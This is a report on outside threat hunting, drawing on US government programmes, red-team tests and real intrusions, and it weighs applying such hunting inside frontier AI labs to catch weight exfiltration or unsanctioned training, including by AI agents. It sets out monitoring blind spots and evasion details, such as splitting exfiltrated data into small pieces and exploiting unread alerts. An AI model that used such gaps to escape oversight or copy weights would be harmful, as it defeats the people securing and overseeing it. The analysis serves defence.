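# Continuous threat hunting by outsiders inside frontier AI labs

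## What threat hunting is and how the US government does it

Threat hunting means searching a computer network for attackers that its automatic alarms have missed. An analyst starts with a guess about how someone might have got in, searches the records of activity on the network's machines, and investigates whatever does not fit. These records, called telemetry, cover logins, programs started, files opened and data sent to outside addresses. Hunters assume that a capable attacker will eventually get past the defences, but that defenders can still shorten the dwell time, which is the time between the attacker's entry and its discovery.

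Most organisations that hunt for threats search their own networks. The United States government also hunts centrally, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which searches networks run by other civilian agencies. A team that searches a network it does not run is an outside hunter, and the agency or company whose network it searches is the host.

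An outside hunter could in principle do the same work inside a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The hunter might look for exfiltration, which is copying files out of the lab's network without permission. Those files include model weights, the numbers a model learns in very expensive training runs, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. They also include code and research notes that would help a rival repeat the work. The hunter might also look for unsanctioned training, meaning a training run that the lab's management, a law or an agreement has not permitted. In both cases the culprit could be an insider, which here means a person or AI agent that misuses legitimate access.

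### How hunting differs from alarms, audits and tests

An automatic alarm goes off when network activity matches a prewritten rule. Many rules are based on indicators of compromise, which are known traces of an attacker, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Threat hunters look for attackers whose activity has matched no rule. The two methods overlap because hunters also search old records for newly learned indicators, and a query that has caught something usually becomes a permanent alarm.

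An audit checks whether defences exist and meet a standard, for example whether every laptop has an encrypted disk and whether former employees have lost their accounts. A network can pass an audit with an intruder already in it, because the auditor examines controls and does not look for intruders. A red team is a group of testers whom the owner has authorised to attack the network to measure its defences. They can show that a way in exists, but finding out whether anyone else has already used it is a threat hunter's job. Audits and red-team tests both help to reduce the attack surface, which is the sum of the points where an attacker could try to enter or misuse a system.

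Unlike threat hunting, an evaluation of an AI model studies the model itself. The evaluator gives the model tasks and observes what it can do or tends to do. An evaluation might show that a model is dangerous in the wrong hands without giving any sign that somebody copied it last week. The two activities are more similar where AI agents work on a company's network under their own accounts, because an agent's actions there leave telemetry much as an employee's do.

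### From the network's edge to the single computer

CISA built its present system in layers, and the failure to catch the SolarWinds attack early did most to shape it. In December 2020 organisations around the world learned that Russian attackers had planted malicious code in an update of SolarWinds Orion, a widely used program for managing networks. Several civilian agencies were among the victims. According to CISA's *Securing Federal Networks*, the attackers had been inside for months before anyone noticed, and some agencies had seen activity that later turned out to be an early sign. Nobody held enough data from all the agencies to connect what each had seen. In May 2021 the president issued an executive order that required agencies to improve their defences and gave CISA a larger role in them.

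The oldest layer is EINSTEIN, a set of sensors where an agency's network meets the internet. It belongs to a programme that DHS set up in 2008, according to testimony to Congress by Sheldon (2023) of the security company CrowdStrike. A federal law dating from December 2015 requires DHS to offer any agency the ability to detect risky traffic to or from its systems, and to block that traffic or remove the harmful part.

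EINSTEIN compares network traffic with what is already known to be malicious. At the September 2023 hearing printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Evaluating CISA’s Federal Civilian Executive Branch Cybersecurity Programs* (2024), the subcommittee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, named that as one long-standing weakness and encrypted traffic as another. When a message is encrypted, a sensor can see where it is going and roughly how large it is, but little of what it contains. EINSTEIN's position at the network edge also limits it, because traffic from an attacker who is already inside and moving between servers may never cross that edge. And a poisoned update from a trusted supplier, as in the SolarWinds case, would have looked like routine business on arrival.

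By the time of the hearing, CISA had announced that it would retire EINSTEIN and move some of its functions to a new Cyber Analytics and Data System. It had asked Congress for $425 million for the new system, which gathers threat data from across CISA in one place for analysis. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the system's funding by 55%.

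The next layer, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), dates from 2012 and is closer to a running inventory than to a search for intruders. The most thorough public account of it is *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report describes automated tools that send data on the devices and software on an agency's network to a collection point. Software there compares the data with the required state, for instance by checking whether a machine's settings meet the federal benchmark. The results go to the agency's dashboard, which CISA can query from a federal dashboard.

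CDM covers four areas: the devices on the network, the people with access to it, the security of the network itself and the protection of data. Contractors install the tools. DHS pays at the start, and most agencies then take over the running costs. GAO puts the programme's estimated cost through 2031 at around $10 billion.

Threat hunters need the inventory because they can't search machines they don't know about. When a supplier announces a serious flaw, an accurate dashboard also shows within hours which agencies run the affected product. GAO examined the dashboards' accuracy by surveying the 23 large civilian agencies, all of which replied. Twenty-two found CDM helpful in reducing their exposure to known flaws and insecure settings, and fourteen thought it had improved their response to incidents at least somewhat. GAO concluded that the programme was meeting those two goals but only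 partly meeting its other two, giving a view of security across the government and reducing the agencies' reporting duties.

The gaps were large in the areas that matter most to threat hunters. Twenty-one of the 23 agencies had not fully deployed the tools for network security and data protection, and several said they were waiting for guidance from CISA. Twenty reported problems with data integration or quality, and 16 had problems with their hardware inventories, such as the same device appearing twice. Seven had to correct data by hand before filing their annual security reports, and three of those had to do it every time. Five found that CDM did not help them at all in managing their cloud assets. DHS accepted GAO's four recommendations and set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a roadmap on the missing tools.

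GAO's favourable findings rest heavily on the opinions of agencies that get tools at reduced cost through CDM. The satisfaction of 22 out of 23 agencies is good evidence that CDM helps with routine security upkeep, but weak evidence that it finds intruders, because the survey did not ask agencies how many intrusions CDM had revealed.

Coverage appears to have improved since then. In June 2026 CDM's programme manager, Matt House, said at a conference that every agency was now on the dashboard, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

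### Software on every machine

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software makes real hunting possible. It records what happens on an endpoint, meaning any laptop, phone or server, and raises alerts. It can also let an analyst act on the machine remotely, for example by cutting it off from the network. The small program that does the recording is called an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI agents. EDR covers much of what EINSTEIN misses because it runs on the machine where messages are encrypted and decrypted, and it records an attacker's movement between two internal servers as readily as traffic from abroad.

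CISA reports over 920,000 EDR agents deployed across 51 agencies. The page is undated, but its latest statistics are from December 2024, so the count is probably about two years old. Officials have since described progress without giving an updated count. Gottumukkala (2026), in *Oversight Hearing*, testified in February as CISA's acting director that the agency had scaled up its EDR technology in 2025 and that its analysts had "near-real-time visibility". In June, House said that CISA had completed all its work to help agencies deploy EDR. CISA also doesn't give a total for civilian federal machines with its figure, so the share covered can't be calculated from it.

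CISA can hunt in an agency's EDR system only if it has access. In October 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are run, told agencies to provide that access. CISA built the Persistent Access Capability, a standing connection that lets its analysts work in an agency's EDR data whenever they choose, instead of asking for access after something has gone wrong. CISA writes that this allows it to carry out "no-notice, proactive hunts with zero operational impacts" on agency networks, and it describes itself as part of a "whole of government" hunting organisation.

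GAO's count does not support such a broad description. CISA officials told the auditors that, as of March 2025, five of the 23 large agencies had fully joined Persistent Access and another five had joined in part. That left 13 of the largest civilian agencies outside it more than three years after OMB's instruction. The 920,000 figure counts programs installed on agencies' machines, many of which CISA's own hunters could not reach through Persistent Access at the time. DHS expected to finish offering access to the remaining willing agencies by 30 January 2026. House's June statement was about helping agencies deploy EDR, which is a different task from connecting them to Persistent Access, and neither House nor Gottumukkala said how many agencies were connected.

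### One hunt, step by step

The following case is made up, figures included, but the sequence is the usual one.

A hunt begins with a hypothesis. Suppose a foreign partner warns CISA about a group that breaks in through remote-access gateways, steals an administrator's password and uses only tools already on the network. There is no malicious file to recognise, so no alarm will sound. The analyst needs to restate the warning as something that records can confirm or refute: if this group is inside an agency, some server has run a file-compression program under an administrator's account that does not normally use that server, and has sent out an unusual amount of data soon afterwards.

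The analyst then writes that sentence as a query in the EDR system's search language. The query searches the past 60 days for every machine where an administrator's account started a compression program, the account had not logged in to that machine during the month before, and more than five gigabytes went to an outside address within a day. Looser thresholds would return too many results to check, and tighter ones would miss a thief who sends out a little data every night.

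Suppose the query returns 212 matches. Nearly all will be innocent, and finding out which is called triage. The analyst sets aside 180 that come from a nightly backup and 25 that come from a software rollout, which leaves seven. The host's staff can explain five of those because they know a colleague was covering for somebody on leave. An outside hunter cannot see that in telemetry, which is one reason why even a hunt that starts without notice tends to end with the hunters talking to the host's staff.

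To confirm an intrusion, the analyst reconstructs what happened on the two remaining servers, including which program launched the compression tool and where the administrator's session came from. The analyst finds that both sessions began at three in the morning at a gateway with an unrepaired flaw, and that the same account had tried to log in to 11 other machines. This is now an incident, but the analyst needs to know how far it extends before anyone acts, since an attacker who sees one machine go offline may switch to another foothold that nobody has found.

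The defenders then evict the attacker, preferably all at once. They isolate the affected machines, reset the stolen passwords, repair the gateway and remove whatever the attacker left behind to get back in. They turn the query into a standing alarm and send the addresses the attacker used to other agencies as new indicators. If the query had returned nothing suspicious, the analyst would have learned only that this sort of theft left no trace in the available records. That result means much less if the agency keeps its records for only 30 days or has servers without EDR.

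Attackers have recently become faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert sent to subscribers on 1 December, concerns attack tools that use large language models to automate stages of an intrusion. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents of this kind, some at civilian federal agencies. In CISA's view, the tools let attackers move faster and reach more targets, but the techniques they use and the flaws they exploit stay the same. If that is right, a good hunting query should remain useful, but defenders will have less time to act on its results.

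### What CISA may do, and what stays with the agency

Section 1705 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, lets CISA hunt for threats and vulnerabilities in federal information systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". It amended section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code to give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA. The Secretary may also access, use and retain information to protect systems, even where other laws restrict its disclosure. Neither power covers national security systems, or systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on military or intelligence missions.

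Yet DHS told GAO that CISA has no authority to make an agency join Persistent Access, and GAO worded its recommendation to cover only willing agencies. This seems to limit CISA's power to hunt without permission, since an agency can decline to connect the tool used for hunting. The wording of the text partly explains why. The Secretary "may" obtain information and the head of an agency "may" hand it over, which removes legal obstacles to sharing but does not require the agency to share. OMB's memorandum does say that agencies "shall" provide access, but by March 2025 fewer than half of the large agencies had joined. In practice, no-notice hunting has depended on the host agreeing once to the connection, after which it is not told about each search.

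Where the connection exists, CISA's analysts can see what the host's EDR records, along with EINSTEIN's data on traffic at the network's edge and CDM's list of devices. They see much less of operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) and internet-connected devices such as cameras, which CDM does not cover, as Representative Robert Menendez pointed out at the 2023 hearing.

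CISA has less power to act on what it finds than to look for it. CISA says that EDR lets analysts "evict adversaries", and the software can isolate a machine remotely. But GAO reports that CISA, discussing faulty CDM data, said it has neither the capability nor the authority to operate inside each agency's IT environment. The host agency resets accounts, repairs servers and decides whether a system can go offline on a working day, and the head of the agency remains responsible for its security.

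The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency directive when there is a known or reasonably suspected threat to an agency's information security, and the head of the agency must then take the lawful action it prescribes. The directive must use the least intrusive means possible and last for the shortest practicable time. Gottumukkala counted three such directives in 2025. If the threat is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow, the Secretary may use the government's own blocking tools directly on the agency's traffic after notifying the agency's head and chief information officer. The Secretary cannot delegate that decision and must report it to Congress within seven days.

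### CyberSentry, the nearest equivalent on private networks

None of these powers gives CISA a general right to hunt on a private company's network. Its programme for private networks is CyberSentry, which a company must request and consent to. The U.S. Code's *CyberSentry program* provides for continuous monitoring of critical infrastructure companies that own or operate industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as turbines and water pumps. These systems must support "national critical functions". The authority lapses on 27 December 2028, according to the legal reference site PolicyRisk.

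CISA places its own hardware and software inside the partner's facilities, where they can observe internal traffic on both the office and industrial networks. The partner must be willing to share detailed network traffic and other telemetry, according to a CISA factsheet (2023). CISA's analysts then search this data, often using sensitive information from the US or allied governments that the company could not obtain. If they find something, they notify the partner and help resolve it, and they send people to the site only if the partner asks. The partner pays nothing. It also gets its own dashboard for the CyberSentry data, according to CISA's *CyberSentry Program Launches Webpage*.

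CyberSentry supplements a company's own defences. *Cyber Threats Facing the Chemical Sector*, Thomas and Kelliher's (2023) slides for a chemical industry meeting, lists dedicated security staff and existing monitoring among the things CISA looks for in a partner. This is presumably because an outside hunter needs someone competent to contact at the company.

The number of companies taking part is not public. Broadband Breakfast's *National Laboratory Ceases Monitoring of U.S. Critical Infrastructure for Cyberthreats* notes that CISA publishes no list of participants. In August 2023, Thomas and Kelliher named six sectors: communications, energy, healthcare, nuclear, transport and water. They were looking for partners in a seventh, chemicals.

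In the case CISA has described most fully, a detection tool matched a known malware signature on a partner's network. Analysts investigated and found an attacker copying data out and downloading more tools to widen the access. Within a few hours of the break-in, they gave the partner a report on what data was exposed, with a first analysis of the tools. The partner isolated the infected systems within hours. This was not strictly a hunt, because an alarm started it, but everything after the alarm followed the path from triage to eviction.

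The SolarWinds case is closer to a hunt. Starting from one piece of news, analysts searched all partners' data at once and knew within hours which partners were at risk. They did much the same after the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit. CISA also says its analysts several times traced suspicious activity to its cause and worked with the partner to stop "unauthorized insider actions". It gives no further detail about these cases, which would have been useful because insiders are among the hardest problems for a lab.

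Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research laboratory in California, analyses CyberSentry data under contract and concentrates on attacks nobody has seen before. In 2022 its team found Chinese surveillance cameras concealed in US infrastructure systems. The team then built tools to look for them and found hundreds on some individual networks.

These are success stories that CISA and its contractor chose to tell. They show that the arrangement can work on a private network, but not how often it does, because they don't include how many partners took part, how many leads were false or how many intrusions the sensors missed.

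The programme was also interrupted when Livermore's contract ran out on 20 July 2025, while DHS and the Department of Energy were still working through a renewal that both had to sign. "Our threat hunters stopped monitoring networks on Sunday," the laboratory's programme head, Nate Gleason, told a House subcommittee two days later, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA replied that CyberSentry remained fully operational. The sensors kept recording and other teams kept reviewing the data, but with fewer people. Other threat-hunting contracts expired in the same period, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

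Funding and staffing are a continuing concern for any programme that depends on analysts. The 2027 budget request would cut CyberSentry's funding by 75%, which CISA attributes to better technology, and would take $15.2 million from the part of CISA that includes threat hunting, while adding $66 million for CDM procurement. In February 2026 CISA had 2,341 employees and planned to keep 888 at work if DHS funding lapsed. Those 888 would have included many of its threat hunters, who would have worked without pay.

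No government programme of this kind is publicly known to have run inside an AI lab. CyberSentry does not fit AI labs well, because its statute is for operators of industrial control systems and AI development is not among the six sectors that CISA named in 2023. A lab with its own power and cooling plant might argue that it qualifies, but it would still have to show that the plant supports a national critical function. Because CISA does not name its partners, the public cannot rule out an undisclosed arrangement, though the lab would have had to ask for it.

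## Whether central hunting finds intruders

To judge a hunting programme, one would want to know what share of all intruders it finds. CISA knows how many intruders its hunters have found, but nobody can calculate the share because nobody knows how many they have missed. A rise in the number found may mean that the hunters have improved or only that there are more attackers.

A hunt that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. CISA (2025) reported on a hunt it carried out with the U.S. Coast Guard at a critical infrastructure facility. They found several security weaknesses but no sign of malicious activity, which doesn't prove that nobody had broken in. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, acknowledged a similar uncertainty in January 2025 when she called the Chinese intrusions her teams had found "likely just the tip of the iceberg" (*Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC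 Cyber Threats*).

Red-team tests avoid this problem because the testers know when they got in and what they did, and can compare that with what the defenders noticed. CISA has published detailed accounts of two such tests. Both tested the host's own defenders, so they show what would have been available to an outside hunter, but not how well one would have done.

### Five months inside a federal agency

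In a SILENTSHIELD assessment, CISA's red team imitates a foreign state's hackers over a long period without warning the defenders. CISA ran one at a large civilian agency in 2023, under the same law that lets it hunt without notice. The team spent the first five of about eight months acting as attackers and the other three working with the agency's staff to improve their defences.

The testers got in through a web server that the agency had not updated and, separately, through a phishing email. They took control of the whole Windows network, reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers, and crossed a trusted connection into another organisation's network. The agency's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, learned about this in the fifth month, when the testers told it.

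The testers had not made detection especially difficult. They never deleted logs, and after meeting their main goals they began imitating less skilled attackers to attract attention. One afternoon a bug in one of their tools sent 8 GB of data across the network, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual.

The agency's EDR software caught and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the file from the phishing email, but staff did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the servers they ran, but the security operations centre never heard about it. The testers could see the administrators searching, so they reinstalled their software in a different place and carried on. A forensics team wrote a report on the original break-in but looked only at the vulnerable servers, and so missed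 how far the testers had spread.

The agency also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days and quarantined files for only 30, and it had moved some important data into storage where nobody analysed it. Its defenders did not monitor DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into addresses, which attackers can use to communicate with their tools. They believed their parent organisation was doing it. A central hunting programme could easily encourage the same mistake, because a host has less reason to monitor its own network if it knows somebody else is doing so.

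During the three months of joint work, the testers held back the names of the files and machines they had used, so that the staff had to find them. The staff wrote a rule based on one tool they had already discovered. It found several similar files but missed the other six kinds of remote-control software on the network. Rules that described an attacker's behaviour worked better and exposed techniques the staff had not known about. To see the full extent of the break-in, the agency had to combine records from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins.

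An outside analyst with access to the agency's EDR system could have read the alerts its own staff had left unread, and would probably have shortened the five months considerably. That is a benefit of central access, but it comes from having a second person check the alerts rather than from hunting for activity that triggered no alert.

### A test in which the defenders hunted

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a test of about three months that a critical infrastructure organisation requested. This organisation did hunt for intruders, but only after CISA gave it a reason to.

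The red team began by sending phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient opened two malicious files, but a security product unknown to the testers blocked both and raised an alert, which nobody read. The testers then got in through a backdoor they found on a public web server. They immediately reported it through official channels because a real attacker could have used it too. The organisation later concluded that an earlier outside security test had probably left it there.

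That report started the hunt. On the Linux part of the network, the defenders studied records of which machines were communicating with each other. They noticed that somebody was using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions, which led them to a management server the testers had taken over. Within several weeks they had removed the testers from all but four machines, and the testers had to spend much of their time trying to get back in. Eventually the organisation told its defenders to stop evicting the testers and only report what they saw, so the test could continue.

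The defenders did much worse elsewhere. About two weeks after getting in, the testers took over a server that controlled logins across the Windows network, and the defenders did not detect it. On some old machines without EDR, the testers went unnoticed for months.

Near the end, the red team staged 13 events meant to provoke a reaction. The table lists six of them. It gives the reactions as the organisation reported them, because the testers could not see everything the defenders did.

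| What the testers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data out of the network | A proxy server probably blocked the first attempt. A second attempt in 100 MB pieces succeeded, and hours later the defenders cut off the machine. |
| Created an account with control of the Windows network | The alert for this was switched off. It worked on a second attempt, after staff had switched it on. |
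| Used a top administrator's account to move between machines | No reaction |
| Sent traffic from a central Windows server straight to an outside machine | No reaction |
| Ran a well-known malicious file on a central Windows server | Security software removed it automatically. |
| Ran simulated ransomware on several workstations | Two of nine users reported it, and staff identified every affected machine. |

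The data theft is the most relevant case for a company with valuable files. A limit on transfer size seems to have stopped the first attempt, but the thieves got around it by sending the data in smaller pieces. The defenders reacted the same day, which is fast compared with most intrusions, but the thieves already had the data.

A third government test had a similar outcome. *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023), a report by the Commerce Department's inspector general, describes simulated attacks against the Office of the Secretary. The office's security operations centre had not configured its tools properly to detect the attacks, and it struggled to respond.

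Three tests are too few to estimate a detection rate, and agencies probably publish the most instructive ones. But all three exposed basic failures, such as unread alerts and badly configured tools. In the two CISA tests, the defenders found much more once somebody told them where to start.

### What happened in real intrusions

The government's sensors never detected the SolarWinds attack. CISA's acting director testified that the campaign had been running since at least September 2019 (Wales, 2021, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*). The government learned of it about 15 months later, in early December 2020. CISA confirmed that the attackers had broken into nine federal agencies. They may have entered SolarWinds' network in January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022).

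FireEye, a private security company that was itself a victim, detected the attack. At a Senate hearing, Rob Portman, the committee's senior Republican, asked why a company had detected it before the government did, CyberScoop reported. Wales replied that no intrusion detection system anywhere had caught the attack, and that FireEye had not used one to discover its own breach, according to MeriTalk.

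CISA (2021) told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that no defender had any indicators for the campaign while it was under way, so EINSTEIN had nothing to match. CISA was also using machine learning to pick out suspicious traffic, and some companies had products that looked for unusual behaviour, but none of these caught the campaign. After somebody else had found the first victim and investigators had indicators, CISA could search EINSTEIN's central traffic records for other agencies that the attackers might have entered.

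The case is weaker evidence about hunting inside networks, because CISA could see very little there at the time. Wales used it to argue for "persistent threat hunting", but hunters might also have missed the attack, because they would have needed to spot what the attackers did after the poisoned update arrived, such as abusing login systems to read email. CISA told Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware, and that it had seen this happen on some networks. It added that some agencies might not be able to work under such a strict rule.

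In the 2023 theft of State Department email, CISA's hunters were already at the department when its own staff raised the alarm. The official account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for DHS. The Board found that hackers linked to China had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge proof that they had logged in to other people's email accounts. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

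The department's security operations centre noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June 2023. The next day it received several alerts from a rule its staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log of access to mailboxes, which the department had only because it paid for a premium Microsoft licence. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft, which had not detected the break-in. CISA's hunters then began collecting data for analysis.

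We can't fairly call this a failure by CISA's hunters without knowing how long they had been there and which systems they were searching. But the department's staff had a log that covered the right activity and knew their own email system well enough to write a useful rule. An outsider may lack both advantages. Microsoft made the log free in July 2023 after lawmakers criticised the company for charging for it, according to CIO Dive.

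Microsoft had much more trouble explaining how the hackers got the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned a team to each, but nine months later they still did not know. The defenders discovered the theft only because the hackers used the key.

In 2024, another civilian agency got its first warning from its own EDR software. CISA helped with the response and criticised the agency for not reviewing its EDR alerts continuously. According to CISA's timeline, quoted by the security company Anvilogic, the attackers got in on 11 July and the software detected one of their tools four days later. Nobody saw that alert, and the attackers went unnoticed for three weeks in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* reports that the agency's emergency plan also had no quick way to give outsiders access, which slowed CISA's responders.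 A standing connection agreed in advance would have avoided at least that delay.

The best public evidence for central hunting comes from Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into at least nine US telecommunications companies. In her January 2025 statement, Easterly wrote that CISA's hunters had already detected the same hackers on federal networks. That detection, together with tips from industry, helped law enforcement obtain copies of servers the hackers had been renting. The government used the copies to learn how large the campaign was and to warn other victims.

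Easterly gave more detail at a public event the same day. "We saw this before we understood it was Salt Typhoon," she said, according to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*. The hunters had taken the activity for a separate campaign and given it a different name. She also said that CISA's view across federal networks had let it connect activity at two civilian bodies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A team that can see only one network could not have made that connection, so this benefit comes specifically from central hunting.

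The evidence is still thin. Easterly would not say when or how the hunters saw the activity, so nobody outside the government can tell how long the hackers had been there or whether an alarm came first. The account also comes from the agency whose work it praises. The discovery also did not stop the group's large-scale attacks on telecommunications companies. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners were still warning that Chinese hackers whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's were keeping long-term access to networks around the world.

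CISA's hunters have also found and removed another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, from critical infrastructure companies, although its members avoided malware and used tools already on the victims' computers.

### How long intruders stay

Security companies publish the closest thing to general statistics. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant, part of Google, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. Somebody outside the organisation told them in 34%, down from 43%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%.

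The 34% covers any warning from outside, including warnings from people who had no access to the victim's network, so it doesn't measure how well outside hunters perform. It does mean that about a third of these victims relied on somebody else to notice the intrusion.

Spies stay much longer than most criminals. The median stay was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got jobs at the victim company. Intrusions involving one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. Attackers install it on equipment such as network appliances, which often can't run EDR. These devices also have little storage, so investigators may find few traces even when they know where to look (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days will have lost all record of how such an attacker got in.

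Mandiant's sample leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered and those that victims dealt with themselves or took to another company. The undiscovered cases matter most here because they probably include many of the most skilful attackers, so the true typical dwell time could be much longer than 14 days.

This also makes dwell time a poor way to judge a hunting programme. If a new team finds three spies who have been on a network for two years, the network becomes safer but its median dwell time goes up. Something like this may explain the increase from 11 to 14 days, which Mandiant attributes largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Either there were more of these cases in 2025 or defenders got better at finding them, and the median doesn't show which.

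In many criminal attacks, one group breaks in and another takes over. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Even a daily hunt would be too slow to intervene before the handover, and only an automatic alarm or block could.

### What repeated hunts can achieve

Repeated hunts can be likely to find an intruder even when each one usually fails. As an invented example, suppose that hunters search a network every month and that each hunt has an independent 20% chance of finding an intruder who is there throughout. The chance that five hunts in a row miss is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one of them finds the intruder is about 67%.

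Now suppose that half of all intruders leave no trace in the records the hunters search. They might be on devices without EDR, or using accounts whose activity nobody logs. The hunters can't find these intruders, so the 20% chance applies only to the rest, and the share of all intruders found after five hunts falls from 67% to 34%. In general, if *v* is the share of intruders who leave a trace and *p* is the chance that one hunt finds such an intruder, the share found after *n* hunts is *v* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ). As *n* grows, the share found gets closer to *v* but never exceeds it.

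| Monthly hunts | Found if every intruder leaves a trace | Found if half leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |
| 12 | 93% | 47% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 49.8% |

The second year of hunting raises the figure in the right-hand column by less than four percentage points, and further hunts would never raise it above 50%.

In this example, better records would help more than extra hunts. If the hunters doubled their hunts from five to ten, they would find 45% of intruders, up from 34%. If they kept to five hunts but collected enough extra data for 80% of intruders to leave a trace, they would find 54%.

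The assumption that hunts are independent is also generous. An intruder who escapes a query in January will probably escape the same query in February, unless the intruder does something new. The SILENTSHIELD agency's rule for one tool would have kept missing the other six no matter how often staff ran it. In the worst case, repeating a hunt adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. Hunters get closer to independence by testing a different hypothesis each time, using new information about attackers or searching different records.

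A clean result should reassure the host less if some intruders leave no trace. Using the same numbers, if there was a 10% chance at the outset that an intruder was present, five hunts that find nothing lower it to about 3.5% if every intruder leaves a trace, but only to about 7% if half do. In the second case, the chance can never fall below about 5%, even after years of clean hunts. Hunters who report finding nothing should therefore also report which machines and logs they could not search.

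Continuous hunting has advantages that the table leaves out. An agency that keeps its logs for 60 days will have lost most of the evidence by the time of an annual hunt, but monthly hunters can search every day's logs before they are deleted. Hunters who already have access can also act on a new indicator within hours, as CyberSentry's analysts did after SolarWinds. If attackers stay for months, hunters get many chances to find them, and the attackers may make a mistake or change their methods in that time.

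Continuous hunting helps least against a quick theft. With a 20% chance of success each month, hunters need five hunts on average to find even an intruder who leaves traces, and the red team in the 2024 test needed only one successful transfer to get its data out. Hunters who arrive after a theft cannot get the copy back, but they can still learn what the thief took, close the way in and warn others.

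## Whether monitoring finds insiders

An outside attacker has to break in, and hunters can look for signs of the break-in. Insiders log in with their own passwords, and their jobs may require them to open confidential files. The only signal may be a change in behaviour, for example when an engineer who usually reads ten design documents a month reads a hundred, or starts saving them somewhere unusual. Most changes like these have innocent explanations, such as a new project.

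Employers can look for warning signs in what people do on their work computers and in what happens to them outside work. The US government does both on a large scale.

### Computer monitoring and record checks

User-activity monitoring records what each person does on an organisation's machines, including which files they open, print, upload or copy to a USB stick. Software compares this with the person's past behaviour and that of colleagues in similar jobs, and an analyst investigates whatever stands out. Many employers also use data loss prevention software, which monitors files leaving the network and can block some of them.

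Continuous vetting checks people against outside records. Investigators used to re-examine people with security clearances only every five to ten years, so serious debt that began soon after a check could go unnoticed for years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal vetting, now receives records automatically from government and commercial databases. Software scans these records for signs of suspicious or criminal activity, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Staff then validate each alert and decide whether it needs a full investigation. In June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

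DCSA (2025) counted about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting in fiscal year 2025. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reported about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025. At that rate, continuous vetting produces roughly 47,000 alerts a quarter. DCSA estimates that it now learns of problem behaviour an average of three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones.

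Few alerts turn out to be serious. DHS classed 93% of its alerts as low risk, according to slides published with the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) reported that by September the split was 92% low, 6% medium and 2% high.

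Most alerts also concern ordinary personal trouble. In early figures that Hakamaa published on the website ClearanceJobs, money and drugs each accounted for nearly a third of alerts, crime for 27% and alcohol for 8%. The programme had enrolled about 1.1 million people, and 51 lost their clearances between May 2016 and December 2017. FedManager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program* describes a success that officials like to cite, in which the system raised an alert the day after a court issued an arrest warrant for attempted murder, and the person was soon in custody without a clearance. Catching such cases is a good reason to have the programme, but this one did not involve stealing secrets.

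None of these figures counts spies or thieves, so they can't show how many malicious insiders continuous vetting finds. Debt may make a person easier to recruit, but most people in debt never betray their employer. Official vetting statistics also deserve caution, because when GAO reviewed clearance data from seven agencies, it found more than 60% unreliable.

The alerts are also creating a backlog. Pending follow-up investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. For the same quarter, the council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs.

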